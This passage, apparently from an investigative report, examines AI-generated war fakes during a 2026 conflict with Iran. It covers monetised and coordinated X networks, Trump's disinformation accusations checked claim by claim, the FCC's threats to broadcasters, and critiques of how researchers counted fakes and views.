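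The two views may be closer than they seem. Iran clearly plans its influence operations, and by 2011 it had recruited thousands of people trained in blogging, multimedia design and similar skills. A government can plan a campaign of mostly real but slanted material and still add a fake when it has no suitable photograph. To find out how often Iran did so, researchers would need to check every picture in a random sample of posts from accounts with proven state ties. To prove that the fakes were planned, they would need evidence such as an order, a budget or an internal report that mentioned them.

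Nobody has produced evidence of that kind for the accounts behind most of the war's fakes. Alimardani told Tuquero that the people using AI to spread Tehran's version of events could be sincere sympathisers or paid contractors, and it is hard to know which. Lesser had seen accounts in India and Pakistan spreading false claims about the war, some apparently for money.

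## Accounts that posted fakes for money or reach

Some of the accounts that Lesser had seen in India and Pakistan were apparently run for money. According to X, almost all the accounts that posted AI-generated videos of the war on its platform were also run for money. Someone who posts for a share of X's revenue has no reason to prefer Iranian victories to Israeli ones. Operators in Pakistan ran accounts that posed as supporters of each side.

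### What X paid for

To join X's Creator Revenue Sharing programme, an account needed a paid subscription, at least 500 verified followers and five million views within three months. The programme's help page, *Creator Revenue Sharing*, also lists the countries where people could receive payments. X paid account owners every two weeks, with a minimum payment of $30, but only after they had passed an identity check.

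At the start of 2026, X more than doubled the money in the programme and began to count only views by subscribers in their home feeds towards payments, according to X's *Creator Updates + $1M Article Contest* (2026). X kept the exact formula secret, so a post's public view count was only a rough guide to its earnings.

One viral fake could supply most of the five million views. The self-described photojournalist's post of the Tel Aviv barrage had 3.8 million in about a week. Gaining followers usually takes longer, so an established account is valuable. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, has shown how people buy and sell accounts that already earn money. Stealing an account with a few thousand followers would also save time, although the thief would still have to get past the identity check.

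### One man and 31 accounts

On 3 March Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, announced that the company had found "a guy in Pakistan" managing 31 accounts that posted AI war videos. Bier wrote in the post, quoted in IANS's *X exposes Pakistani operator running 31 accounts*, that all 31 were hacked accounts and that their usernames had changed on 27 February to "Iran War Monitor" or a variant.

That was the day before the war. The man may have expected it, since tension between the United States and Iran was already high. But Bier may have been using Californian time, in which 27 February lasted until 11:30 a.m. on the 28th in Tehran. In that case, the man may have renamed the accounts just after the first strikes.

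Asked whether anyone was paying for the propaganda, Bier answered that it was "just broke people trying to scalp creator rev share", according to NDTV's *X Exposes Pakistan Man Using 31 Accounts To Post AI Videos*. Bier added that X had recently caught "IDF Girl" (Israel Defense Forces) accounts run from Pakistan. Tress, in *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant*, took this as a sign that not all the fakes were anti-Israel. But Bier did not say that the man with the 31 accounts also ran the "IDF Girl" accounts, so they are better evidence about the trade in general than about him.

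All the evidence for the case comes from X. News outlets repeated Bier's posts without naming the man, listing the 31 handles or finding out what the accounts had earned. X could probably tell that one person controlled them, because it can see how its users log in. His motive is less clear. NDTV also reported that he had hacked the accounts himself and pushed pro-Iran content, but Bier's posts establish neither. He could have bought the accounts from whoever stole them. He may also have had difficulty collecting the money, because Pakistan was not among the payout countries listed on X's help page in August.

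There is better evidence that such businesses exist. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) interviewed a devout Muslim in Pakistan who made Islamophobic AI videos for British audiences and also ran accounts that shared verses from the Quran. He said he earned around $1,500 a month from one Facebook page. He has no known connection to the 31 accounts, but his case supports Bier's point that the politics of a post can be a poor guide to its creator's beliefs.

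Bier announced the discovery alongside a rule that suspended payments for 90 days to users who posted unlabelled AI war videos. In March X announced that it would give more weight to views from an account's home region, which would have hurt operators in Pakistan with American audiences, but it withdrew the plan within a day, according to Social Media Today. Indicator reports that Musk had stepped in. The following month X cut payments to accounts that mostly recycled other people's posts, according to EMARKETER's *X cuts aggregator payouts to curb spam and reward original creators*.

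X closed Creator Revenue Sharing on 7 September. Tubefilter's *X replaces revenue sharing model with new program centered around original content* (2026) describes the replacement program, which rewards "original and authentic content". Bier was no longer head of product by then, according to The Desk's *X.com to revamp revenue-sharing program for content creators* (2026).

### Signs of a shared operator

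Readers cannot see X's login records, but they can start by checking the "About this account" panel, which X added to profiles in November 2025. It shows where X estimates the account is based, which region's app store its owner used, and how often the username has changed.

*Not From Tehran*, by the Indian fact-checking organisation DFRAC, lists accounts that displayed Iranian flags or claimed to be in Tehran while X's panel placed them in Pakistan, Afghanistan or Bangladesh. One of them, irantimes3, falsely reported that Netanyahu's body had been found in rubble. DFRAC also looked for false claims about India, which may be one reason its list includes so many Pakistani accounts. There is no known link between these accounts and Bier's 31.

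X's location label can be wrong if someone uses a VPN or, as Fortune (2025) noted, opened their account while abroad. Such an error could plausibly explain one odd account, but is much less likely to explain a dozen supposedly Iranian news services that all appear to be somewhere else.

A change of subject matters more than a change of username, for example if an account that posted about football in January calls itself a war monitor in March. A new username alone is not suspicious, since people marry, change jobs and rename their businesses. Readers can check what an account used to be by scrolling back to its older posts or searching for other users' old replies, which often still contain the previous handle.

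Paid verification is a similar clue. Silverman and Mantzarlis (2026), in *Briefing*, found that every account in their sample with a published Community Note for misleading war footage had a blue tick. They inferred that the accounts were eligible for payment, but a subscription was only one of the conditions. Millions of honest users also pay for the tick, so its date is more informative. X displays the month when an account became verified, and a "news agency" that subscribed in the week the war began deserves more suspicion than one that subscribed two years earlier.

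Reposts can reveal which accounts work together. A reader can check by counting how many of an account's last 50 reposts came from the same few users. FDD's *Pro-Iranian X Accounts Posing as Chinese, Russian, and North Korean* (2026) counted reposts among eight accounts, nearly all of which started posting after the first strikes. By 11 March they had reposted one another 286 times and published identical material 132 times. One, created in February, already had more than 100,000 followers.

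Searching X for an unusual sentence from the post, in quotation marks, can find other accounts that used the same caption. Ordinary users copy headlines, so a shared headline means little. A shared spelling mistake, or the same picture and text on several accounts within minutes, is much less likely to be a coincidence.

These checks can show that several accounts probably have the same operator, but not that a particular video is fake. They also miss people who spread fakes under their own names, such as the American businessman Grant Cardone, who posted the AI-generated video of the burning Burj Khalifa. He had not deleted the post or apologised by the time Silverman and Mantzarlis wrote about it, and he ignored Bier's invitation to label it.

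### Two networks with a billion views

All of these signs appear in ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026), the most detailed study of such accounts. Its analysts found the first accounts in X's "For You" feed, where an algorithm recommends posts. They recorded each account's names, creation date, verification and location, then traced its reposts to find more accounts. Finally, they measured views and searched for identical posts published close together. This led them to two networks, which they named BRICS4CLICKS and Verified4War.

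| | BRICS4CLICKS | Verified4War |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts studied | 23 | 18 |
| Views, 28 February to 27 March | Over 772 million | Over 370 million |
| Location according to X | West Asia | South or Southeast Asia for 14 of the 18 |
| Changed username | 80% after the war began | All in March |
| Reposts that came from the same network | 82% | 91% |
| Common disguises | News outlets from Iran, Russia, China, India or North Korea | News outlets, parodies of leaders, US military accounts |

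Verified4War depended heavily on an account called "Times of Iran News", which had changed its name 69 times since 2021. It produced about 40% of the network's views and 35% of the posts that the other accounts reposted. All 18 accounts had paid subscriptions, and most had become verified in February or March. Seven of them posted the same picture of Netanyahu within 24 hours, with similar captions about his death. ISD thinks the network used the word "parody" in some of its accounts' names to get around X's ban on impersonation.

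The audience for BRICS4CLICKS was spread more evenly across its accounts, sixteen of which had at least one post with over a million views. Some of the accounts also formed smaller groups. Those with "urgent" in their handles reposted one another more than they reposted those with "press" or "tv".

The repost shares are slightly weaker evidence of coordination than they look, because the analysts used reposts to find some of the accounts. But the shared picture of Netanyahu, the wave of new names and the cluster of verification dates also suggest coordination. The eight accounts FDD identified used similar disguises, and X placed most of them in West Asia too. Some may have belonged to BRICS4CLICKS, in which case two groups of researchers independently noticed the same coordination.

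Both networks posted AI-generated fakes along with other content. The most-viewed BRICS4CLICKS post named the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. An account called "News Now" got more than 11 million views for an AI-generated video of an attack on Tel Aviv that was labeled as AI. Other fakes, of captured American soldiers and falling American jets, had no label. The networks' combined total of more than a billion views includes views of both fake footage and other posts.

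ISD could not establish who ran either network, or whether they wanted money or political influence. Iran's embassies in South Africa and Australia shared BRICS4CLICKS posts, as did Mikhail Ulyanov, Russia's representative to international organisations in Vienna. Such reposts are weak evidence of state control, and ISD found no other sign of state links.

X's list of countries where it could pay people is another clue, though a weak one. It includes India, Bangladesh and most of Southeast Asia, so operators of Verified4War in those places could have collected payments, but any in Pakistan would have needed an accomplice or a payment account elsewhere. The list leaves out Iran. It also leaves out Iraq, Lebanon, Syria and Yemen, which ISD names among the possible locations for BRICS4CLICKS, so an operator in any of those four would have faced the same obstacle. Other countries in the region,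 such as Turkey and Jordan, are on the list.

Verified4War also relied more on bait such as "do you stand with Iran", which invites replies from both supporters and opponents. That would suit someone who wanted to be paid for engagement, but a propagandist who wanted a large audience might do the same.

### What the views were worth

Timothy Graham, a digital media expert at the Queensland University of Technology, estimated for BBC Verify that X could pay about $8 to $12 per million views by verified users. If V is the number of views in millions, s the share of them that counts towards payment and r the rate per million, the earnings are

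V × s × r

Nobody outside X knows what share of these accounts' views counted (s). If every view counted (s = 1), BRICS4CLICKS would have earned between 772 × $8 and 772 × $12 for the month, or about $6,200 to $9,300, which is the most it could have made at Graham's rates. Divided equally among 23 accounts, that is about $270 to $400 each. If only one view in ten counted, the average account would have made $27 to $40 in four weeks and could easily have missed the $30 minimum for a two-week payment.

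Graham also called viral AI content "basically a money printer", which describes the low costs better than the income. An eight-second clip from Google's Veo cost $1.20 to $3.20 at developer prices, and a clip at the higher price would need 270,000 to 400,000 paid views to cover its cost. Reposting somebody else's fake costs nothing, which may be one reason the same few videos appeared on so many accounts. One person who controlled all of BRICS4CLICKS might have made a good income from very little work, but 23 people sharing the money would not have.

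Older figures from Fortune (2024) give very different results. One creator reported receiving $102.57 for 30 million views, or $3.42 per million. Charlie Light, who runs accounts for businesses, said clients' posts tended to earn $30 to $100 per million views ($0.03 to $0.10 per thousand). The table applies each rate to both networks, assuming every view qualified for payment.

| Basis for the rate | Per million views | BRICS4CLICKS | Verified4War |
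|---|---|---|---|
| One creator's payment, 2024 | $3.42 | $2,600 | $1,300 |
| Graham's estimate, 2026 | $8–12 | $6,200–9,300 | $3,000–4,400 |
| Light's clients, 2024 | $30–100 | $23,000–77,000 | $11,000–37,000 |

Fortune's article was mainly about a much larger payment, the $263,000 that the YouTube star Jimmy Donaldson, known as MrBeast, made from a video with 156 million views. Light was certain that X had favoured the video, so the payment is a poor guide to what an anonymous war account would earn.

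The 2024 figures are also of limited use, because X has since doubled the pool of money and changed which views count. The highest rate in the table is nearly 30 times the lowest, so $9,300 is an upper limit only if Graham's estimate is about right. ISD found the networks through posts that X was already recommending, so they were unusually successful, and most people who posted war fakes for money probably earned less per account.

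Bier claimed that in 99% of cases the people behind such accounts were trying to "game monetization". Low earnings do not contradict this, because people can try to earn a payment without getting it, and a few hundred dollars buys more in some countries than in others. X knows which accounts had signed up for payments, but Bier gave the figure in a reply on X and published no data behind it. A user who signs up for payments may also believe in the cause.

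Other evidence suggests that 99% is too high, at least as a share of everyone who spread AI fakes on X. Researchers told AFP that a vast number of these users were not in the payment programme. The Journal's headline, *State actors are behind much of the visual misinformation*, also seems to conflict with Bier's figure. Both could be true if Bier was counting accounts and the headline refers to material that people saw, because a few state accounts with large audiences could reach more people than thousands of small ones. To settle the matter, X would have to publish how many of the accounts it caught had applied for payments, how much they had received and how many views they had.

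### Crying Americans and Iranian pilots

Accounts can also profit from fakes without being paid by a platform. Tuquero (2026), writing for PolitiFact, found 11 accounts on TikTok, Facebook and YouTube that mostly posted AI-generated American soldiers, many of them crying. Their fake military videos had 29.6 million views in total, and the accounts had more than 174,000 followers. In one video, a woman standing in snow and ice tells her parents she is soaked and asks, "Do I earn your follow and your thumbs up yet?"

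Followers are valuable because an operator can later send them to a shop or a scam. A Facebook page called "Brave Marine", with 31,000 followers, linked to a website advertising jobs at a shipping company. The phone number in the website's registration had previously been linked to fraud campaigns. Facebook said it had not been paying the pages Tuquero asked about, so the calculation for X does not apply to them. Many of the accounts had no obvious way to make money, though some may have been collecting followers first.

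The videos were often easy to recognise as fake. A woman in an April video says it is almost Christmas, the name on her uniform is gibberish, and "U.S." has three full stops. Rank badges were missing or in the wrong place. Looking at the whole account helps even more, since a real soldier's page does not feature a different person each day reading nearly the same script. Some videos carried AI labels, yet commenters did not seem to realise the soldiers were invented. Shannon Razsadin, who heads a charity for military families, said the videos made relatives more anxious.

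In late February, TikTok accounts also began to post AI-generated videos of female soldiers in Iranian uniforms who stood in front of fighter jets and said, "Habibi, come to Iran", a version of a popular travel joke. Iran does not allow women to serve in combat, and many of the women in the videos wore no headscarf, which Iranian law requires in public.

Alethea's *A Network of Inauthentic Accounts Promoting Iranian Military Strength* counted more than 25 million views within days for videos of women praising Iran's armed forces. Alethea, an American company that sells tools for detecting such campaigns, found that the accounts all used the same caption, about Iranians raising their voices "for freedom, justice, and human rights". Many had names like fatimah_8292 and fatimah15878, and most were created around February. Some had no followers but millions of likes, which suggests that someone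 had bought or automated the likes. The videos also carried hashtags from Iran's protest movement, so people searching for news of the protests would have found them.

TikTok removed 52 of the accounts for spam, fake engagement and breaches of its AI rules. Their clips had more than 10 million views, according to ThePrint's *Iranian women in military uniform flooding social media are AI* (2026). But NDTV's *Are Iranian Women In Combat Against US, Israel?* reports that TikTok said the accounts did not look like part of a covert influence operation, and suggested that some users were copying a trend for views and income. Alethea called the videos an apparent information operation that might be part of a wider Iranian effort, but did not identify who was behind them.

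TikTok's view deserves weight because it has account data that Alethea lacks, but a platform also has a reason to blame spammers rather than a foreign government. Alethea has an incentive too, since it sells protection against influence operations. Its evidence of coordination is strong, but a spammer would also produce identical captions and batches of new accounts. Cyabra, another company in the same business, makes a similar leap when it treats synchronised posts, reused material and fixed sets of hashtags as signs of a centralised pro-Iranian campaign, one wave of which portrayed American failure. If Bier was right about the man in Pakistan, his 31 accounts could have produced the same patterns.

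The clips kept appearing after the bans and spread to Instagram and Facebook. Anyone could download and repost them, so even proof of who made the first video would not show why a later account shared it.

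## Trump's accusations against Iran, claim by claim

On 15 March 2026, President Trump blamed Iran for the war's fakes and accused American news organisations of helping to spread them. In a post on Truth Social, his own platform, he called AI a "Disinformation weapon" and wrote that Iran was "working in close coordination with the Fake News Media". He repeated the accusations to reporters on Air Force One that evening and at the White House the next day.

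Trump's examples were a burning aircraft carrier, "kamikaze boats", damaged American refuelling planes, burning buildings in several countries and a rally of 250,000 people. He called all of them fake, but he used the word for invented pictures, events he said never happened and news reports he disputed, so each example has to be checked separately.

### The burning aircraft carrier

Trump was right that the USS Abraham Lincoln was not on fire and that fake footage showed it burning. On 1 March the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit the ship with four ballistic missiles. By midday on 2 March, an X post saying that missiles had sunk it had 8 million views, according to *Videos do not show missile strike on USS Abraham Lincoln* (Tuquero, 2026).

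Tuquero examined two videos. In one, the planes had unrealistic shapes, and the deck had no empty space on one side of the painted runway lines, although photographs of the real ship show some there. A missile could not have torn that strip away, because the edge of the deck was clean. The other video was recycled footage that had been online since June 2025 and may have come from a video game rather than AI.

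Trump said he had believed the footage at first. He described calling "the General" about the carrier because "it looks like it's burning down", according to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks During a Board of Trustees Meeting* (2026), the official transcript of his White House remarks on 16 March. The transcript's notes identify the general as Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Trump said Caine told him that the ship was not burning and that nobody had fired even a bullet at it. "This is my first glimpse of AI and what they've done with it," Trump recalled saying. He did not say when he made the call or which video he had seen.

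Trump was wrong to write that the carrier "was not even shot at". Two weeks before his post, US Central Command's denial of 1 March had acknowledged that Iran fired missiles, saying "The missiles launched didn't even come close". Naval Today's *Trump* (2026) reports that on 24 March Trump said Iran had fired 101 missiles at the ship and American forces had shot down every one. He gave no date for that attack, which may have come after his post.

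It is also unclear whether Iran made the videos. Iran officially made the false claim of a hit, but one of the fakes carried the name of an Instagram account that no longer exists, and nobody has publicly traced it to the Iranian government.

At a briefing on 19 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that Iran was making up "fake reports and fake images to lie to their own people", Tuquero reported. That accusation fits the Guards' claim, which Iranian media carried. It fits the viral videos less well, because almost nobody in Iran could open X that month, so most of those 8 million views must have come from abroad.

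### Boats, buildings and planes

"The kamikaze boats don't exist," Trump told reporters on Air Force One, according to Senate Democrats' transcript, *President Trump Speaks to Reporters On Board Air Force One* (2026). He argued that American forces would have hit the boats if they were real, and asked why nobody had seen them.

People had seen Iran's explosive boats. *Trump accuses Iran of using AI to spread disinformation* (Cai, 2026) reports that Reuters verified images, filmed from the Iraqi port of Basra, in which the boats appear to attack two fuel tankers. The attack killed at least one crew member. Even without the footage, a lack of sightings would be weak evidence that the boats did not exist, because a boat built to blow itself up may be small and easy to hide, and little is left to find after an attack. Trump did not say which pictures he meant, so he may have seen a separate AI-generated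 video of such boats, but that would not make the boats themselves fake.

Trump made the same mistake on 16 March, when he said that Iran had shown burning high-rises in Tel Aviv and burning buildings in Qatar and Saudi Arabia, but that the buildings "weren't hit". Fakes of all three places existed, but Iranian missiles had also struck Tel Aviv and Qatar's gas facilities, and the Saudi government had confirmed a fire at the US embassy in Riyadh. Later in the same appearance, Trump said that Iran's missiles had "hit Qatar, Saudi Arabia, U.A.E., Bahrain, Kuwait", and that this had shocked him.

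Trump's accusation about the refuelling planes concerned a newspaper report and did not involve AI. According to CAFE's *Can the FCC Strip Broadcasters of Their Licenses Over War Coverage?* (2026), The Wall Street Journal reported on 13 March, citing US officials, that an Iranian missile strike had damaged five of the planes at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. Trump called this false. On Air Force One he said the newspaper had described the planes as "all essentially destroyed", which is a much stronger claim than "damaged". He said four had no damage and the fifth had a little.

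Trump therefore confirmed that at least one plane was damaged. An AI detector cannot show whether the number was one, as he said, or five, as the newspaper's unnamed officials said. Repair records or a sharp satellite image of the base could, but by 13 March Planet Labs was holding back its images of the area for two weeks.

### The rally of 250,000

Trump also said Iran had shown a picture of about 250,000 people in a square declaring their love for Khamenei. He said the picture was "totally AI generated" and the rally "never took place". He dated it to three or four days earlier, which would be 11 or 12 March.

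Large crowds did gather in Tehran that week. Reuters and other news organisations published photographs of crowds there after Mojtaba Khamenei became supreme leader, and Cai notes that there had been several pro-government demonstrations in Iran since the war began. An Associated Press photograph dated 11 March, used by PolitiFact (2026), shows a funeral procession in Tehran for military officials and civilians, with one mourner holding a poster of the new leader. It is unclear whether Trump had this event in mind.

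The figure of 250,000 is more doubtful. A brief search by Reuters found no Western report that used it. At two to four people per square metre, such a crowd would fill 62,500 to 125,000 square metres, or roughly nine to eighteen football pitches. A checker with a wide photograph could mark the edges of the crowd on a map, measure the area and see whether the number is possible. If the number proved far too high, somebody would have exaggerated the size of the rally, which is different from inventing the rally.

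At least one AI-altered video of a pro-Khamenei crowd was circulating by 10 March, but it mocked the new leader, who had not appeared in public, by showing people cheering a cardboard cutout of him. *FAKE Video Shows Iranian Crowd Cheering For Cardboard Cutout* (Tereszcuk, 2026) found that the original video showed a framed photograph instead.

Trump said he had found out that day that the rally was fake, but he did not say from whom. The only reason he offered was that anyone familiar with Iran would know that 250,000 people would not stand in a square and praise Khamenei. The government's unpopularity is a fair reason to look closely at a picture of an adoring crowd, but it doesn't show that the picture is AI-generated, since even an unpopular government can bring out supporters, state employees and mourners.

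### "Close coordination" with the media

Trump gave no evidence that news organisations had worked with Iran. He wrote that the outlets that "generated" the carrier story should face treason charges. Dale reports in *Trump's barrage of false or unproven claims about the Iran war* that CNN then looked for mainstream American outlets that had promoted the fake videos and found only ones that had debunked them, including PolitiFact, Newsweek and The New York Times.

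When CNN asked the White House for examples, spokesperson Anna Kelly sent links to one Israeli, one Turkish and one Saudi outlet. All three had quoted Iran's claim to have hit the carrier, but none had shown the fake videos. Quoting a government's false statement without checking it can be bad journalism, but an outlet can do it without any contact with that government. Kelly then said that news outlets, including American ones, were "constantly amplifying" Iranian propaganda. That is a much weaker accusation, because an outlet can amplify propaganda by accident.

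Some newsrooms did publish fakes. DW and other German outlets, for example, ran the SalamPix pictures that Baig and Kietzmann traced. This is the best support for the idea that Iranian fakes got into the Western press, but the editors were deceived into publishing them.

The word "knowingly" in Trump's post is the hardest part to defend. On Air Force One, Trump accused a reporter named Jeff of having known the rally was fake when he covered it. Jeff said he hadn't known. "You know it," Trump replied. Yet Trump had just said that the pictures of the rally had surprised him too, and that he had only learned that day that it was fake.

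### Carr's threat to broadcasters

The day before Trump's post, Brendan Carr threatened broadcasters over their coverage of the war. Carr chairs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American television and radio stations. He wrote on X that broadcasters "running hoaxes and news distortions" could still "correct course before their license renewals come up", and that stations that did not operate in the public interest would lose their licences. Carr named no network or false story, according to CBS News' *FCC chair threatens news networks' licenses amid Trump's criticism*. Trump wrote the next day that he was "thrilled".

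Carr had limited power to carry out the threat. He had attached a post in which Trump attacked The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal, but the FCC has no power over newspapers. Anna Gomez, the commission's only Democrat, pointed out that it licenses local stations rather than networks and that no licences were due for renewal until 2028, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FCC Chairman Brendan Carr targets news outlets* (2026). The FCC had not revoked a television licence in more than 40 years. But Carr had told Reuters the week before that the FCC could demand renewals early, according to Media Confidential (2026), a broadcasting industry blog.

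On 28 April the FCC ordered the eight stations that ABC owns to apply for license renewal at least two years early. The order followed the March threat, but its connection to the war is weak. In a June letter to Senator Edward Markey, who had called the threat a violation of the First Amendment, Carr (2026) said the reason was an investigation into whether ABC's parent company, Disney, had discriminated by race or sex. That investigation began in March 2025, almost a year before the war.

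Critics suspected another motive. The order came one day after Trump demanded that ABC fire the comedian Jimmy Kimmel over a joke about the first lady. In July Carr said the review would also consider ABC's decision not to broadcast a speech by Trump about past elections, which is hard to reconcile with a case about hiring.

ABC sued in August, and on 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan blocked the FCC's early license review while the lawsuit continues. AliKhan found that ABC was likely to prove that the government had retaliated against it for its speech, and wrote, "This is not a close case." But Kunzelman and Bedayn report in *Judge blocks FCC push for early license review for ABC* that the judge refused to forbid other threats against ABC because the network had not said what they might be. The FCC called the decision wrong and said it expected to win.

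By late November the Press Freedom Tracker had recorded no station losing its licence over the war. Gomez thought the threats would fail in court but called their chilling effect "very real". That effect is hard to measure because a station that drops a report on a damaged base to avoid trouble has no reason to announce it.

### A real campaign and a convenient explanation

Trump's warning was probably right in general. By the time he spoke, an Iranian embassy and a state-linked newspaper had posted AI-generated fakes, and researchers had exposed a covert network in Iran that did the same. Iran had also used AI this way before. In December 2023 an Iranian group broke into streaming services in the United Arab Emirates, Canada and Britain and showed a broadcast with an AI-generated newsreader. OPB's *Iran's propaganda machine trolls Trump* (2026) quotes Emerson Brooking of the Atlantic Council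 as saying that Iran's mockery of Trump was reaching Americans in ways its earlier propaganda had not.

Brooking also told Tuquero that the White House seemed "increasingly set on linking any setback in the war effort to Iranian disinformation". The refuelling planes are the clearest example. American officials had told an American newspaper about the damage, and two days later Trump listed the newspaper's report among Iran's AI fakes. The Week's *FCC's Carr warns networks over Iran war coverage* says Hegseth spent part of 13 March complaining about CNN's coverage, especially a report, also unrelated to AI, that the administration had not prepared for Iran to close the Strait of Hormuz.

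The two readings are compatible, and the evidence supports both. It is harder to say whether Trump meant to discredit accurate reports. After being fooled by one fake, he may have sincerely begun to suspect fakes everywhere, as other people did that month. But that doesn't explain his claim about the refuelling planes well, because there was no picture for him to misjudge. Whatever he intended, anyone who believed him would have dismissed a real attack that killed a sailor, which is an example of the liar's dividend.

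Trump did not publish the accounts involved or the evidence tying them to Iran, which could have made his warning more credible. His administration had already closed two offices that did such work. The Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, saying this would free resources for more urgent priorities and reduce the risk of politically motivated prosecutions. Two months later, Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the successor to the State Department's Global Engagement Center and accused it of censoring Americans.

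In 2018, during Trump's first term, the center launched the Iran Disinformation Project to expose Tehran's false messages. The government shelved the project the next year, after it began trolling journalists, activists and academics on Twitter. That was a good reason to supervise such work more closely, but closing the offices left fewer officials to find out who had made the videos of the burning carrier.

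## How many fakes there were and how many people saw them

Trump gave five examples of AI-generated fakes on 15 March. Two days earlier, The New York Times had reported finding more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos of the war, according to The Decoder. That same month, BBC Verify found fakes with hundreds of millions of views, and Cyabra's *The AI Propaganda War* (2026) reported more than 37,000 posts with 145 million views. The figures differ partly because the Times counted distinct images and videos, while BBC Verify added up views and Cyabra counted both individual posts and views.

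Counting posts instead of distinct fakes can raise a total several hundredfold. BBC Verify found one fake video of Tel Aviv in more than 300 posts. If each of the Times's 110 fakes had appeared in 300 posts, the total would have been 33,000, close to Cyabra's figure. The match is a coincidence, since few fakes spread as widely as that one, but it shows that the Times and Cyabra could have been counting the same material.

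### Counting separate fakes

The Times found its 110 fakes on platforms including X, TikTok and Facebook in the first two weeks of the war. Some showed explosions in Tel Aviv that never happened, streets that nobody had attacked, and protesting soldiers who did not exist. Others showed the USS Abraham Lincoln on fire.

A count of distinct fakes includes a popular clip only once, however many people repost it. The total still depends on how the counters treat altered versions. Mirroring a clip or adding a caption makes a new file but arguably not a new fake, so two careful teams could get different totals from the same posts.

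The real number must be higher than 110, because the count includes only fakes that a journalist came across, suspected and could show were made with AI. A clip that 2,000 people saw in a small Facebook group would probably never reach a newsroom. A very good fake might reach one and still not be counted, because detectors can miss it, as they missed the video of the airliner in Riyadh.

Newsrooms could estimate how many fakes they missed by comparing their lists. If one team finds a fakes, another team working separately finds b, and m of them are on both lists, the total is roughly

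a × b / m

Suppose another newsroom had found 60 fakes in the same two weeks, and 22 of them were among the Times's 110. The estimated total would be 300. That would probably be too low, because both teams would mostly notice viral fakes, so their lists would overlap more than two random samples would.

### Counting claims and fact-checks

NewsGuard's *2026 Iran War False Claims Tracking Center* (Marchl, Rubinson and colleagues, 2026) had listed 169 false claims about the war by 13 November, up from 151 by 28 August. The list grew by about six claims a week in the first six months and fewer than two a week after that. There may have been fewer new falsehoods in autumn, or NewsGuard may have spent less time looking for them.

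The total of 169 false claims combines AI fakes, recycled footage and real footage that people dismissed as fake. One claim on the list is that a video and a photo showed Iranian missiles hitting the Lincoln, but both were older than the war. Another concerns a real photograph of a missile, to which someone had added an inscription with AI. A third is that a genuine video of Netanyahu was AI-generated.

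NewsGuard says the false claims gradually moved from misrepresented photos and videos to AI-generated ones, and increasingly included accusations that real material was AI-generated. NewsGuard's total does not separate the claims by kind. It also says the claims had "hundreds of millions of views". It used the same phrase in August and November, and the phrase could mean anything from 200 million to nearly a billion.

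*Disinformation about the US–Israel war on Iran* (2026), by the EU-funded network EDMO, surveyed 34 European fact-checking organisations, which published 1,690 fact-checking articles in March. Of these, 665 were about the war. Across all subjects, 338 were about AI-generated or AI-altered material.

EDMO doesn't say how many articles were about both the war and AI. But it counted 338 articles on AI, so at least 327 of the 665 war articles, or 49%, were not about AI. The real share was probably higher, because fact-checkers were also finding AI-generated material about Hungary's election that month.

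Full Fact's *AI images, old videos and false viral claims* (2026) reports that the charity had identified at least 15 miscaptioned videos and eight AI-generated images by 13 March, which it called "just the tip of the iceberg". This is a small sample from one organisation, but together with EDMO's figures it suggests that AI-generated fakes made up no more than about half of the false material that fact-checkers dealt with.

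The number of articles also depends on how many fact-checkers are working and what they choose to cover. If 34 organisations debunk the same clip, they produce 34 articles about one fake, and obscure fakes may not be covered at all. According to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026), the Persian-language site Factnameh published 92 fact-checks and investigative reports between 28 February and 8 April. These included military investigations and analyses of social media, so the total is not a count of fakes either.

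### What Cyabra's 37,000 items were

Cyabra examined X, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok from 28 February to 7 March and published its report on 9 March. It describes the 37,000 items as "AI-generated or manipulated narratives" in the summary and as "content units promoting Iran's narrative in the war" on the next page. A sincere message of support for Iran posted with a genuine photograph would fit only the second description.

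In a later article, Cyabra describes the 37,000 items differently again, as posts that inauthentic accounts had generated and amplified. The report contains many examples of AI-generated videos but does not give their share of the total, so 37,000 should not be used as a count of AI fakes.

Cyabra attributes the total of 145 million views to a campaign that used tens of thousands of fake accounts, but it counted about 18 million potential views for content from fake accounts, roughly an eighth of the total. If both figures measure views in the same way, the other 127 million came from accounts that Cyabra had not classified as fake. Some of the people behind those accounts may have been working for Iran under their own names, but others could have been sincere supporters, people trying to make money or users sharing something that had shocked them.

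The number of accounts is hard to reconcile with the number of items. Cyabra classified 19% of the accounts involved as fake, so 20,000 fake accounts would mean about 105,000 accounts altogether, or nearly three for every item. That is possible if most accounts only shared or commented on other people's posts, but Cyabra doesn't explain it. Cyabra also doesn't explain in the report how it identified fake accounts or how often it makes mistakes.

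The 37,000 items had 145 million views, an average of about 3,900 each, but the views were very unevenly spread. Three videos from the TikTok account @iranwar49 had 7 million, 5 million and 1.1 million views, together 9% of the total. Another of Cyabra's examples had just over 70 views. The account that Cyabra calls a "key leader" published 44 posts, but one video accounted for 2.9 million of its 3.3 million views. Most of the 37,000 items may have reached almost nobody, and finding or missing a few popular videos could change the total by millions.

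TikTok supplied 72% of the views that Cyabra counted, Facebook 18%, X 9.8% and Instagram 0.2%. Cyabra's count was clearly incomplete. Its share for X works out at about 14 million views in eight days. One X post saying that missiles had sunk the Lincoln had 8 million views on the third day, and the two networks that ISD studied on X had more than a billion in four weeks, although many of their posts contained no fakes. BBC Verify's total for AI fakes, published around the end of the first week, was also larger than Cyabra's total for all four platforms. Cyabra's figures are therefore poor evidence that TikTok was the most important platform for these fakes, though it may have been.

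### Cyabra's case that Iran was in charge

Cyabra bases its case for a centralised Iranian operation on the timing of posts, as well as on reused captions and hashtags. On 5 March, for example, 1,053 posts appeared at 07:00 UTC and another 1,191 at 11:00. If these posts were among the 37,000 items, both counts were far above the average of about 190 an hour.

Those hours were 10:30 and 14:30 in Tehran, and noon and 16:00 in Pakistan, when most people are awake. Dramatic news can also make thousands of strangers post at once. Cyabra could have checked whether this had happened by comparing the bursts with all posts about the war. If posts overall had risen just as sharply at the same times, the bursts would not be evidence of a hidden organiser.

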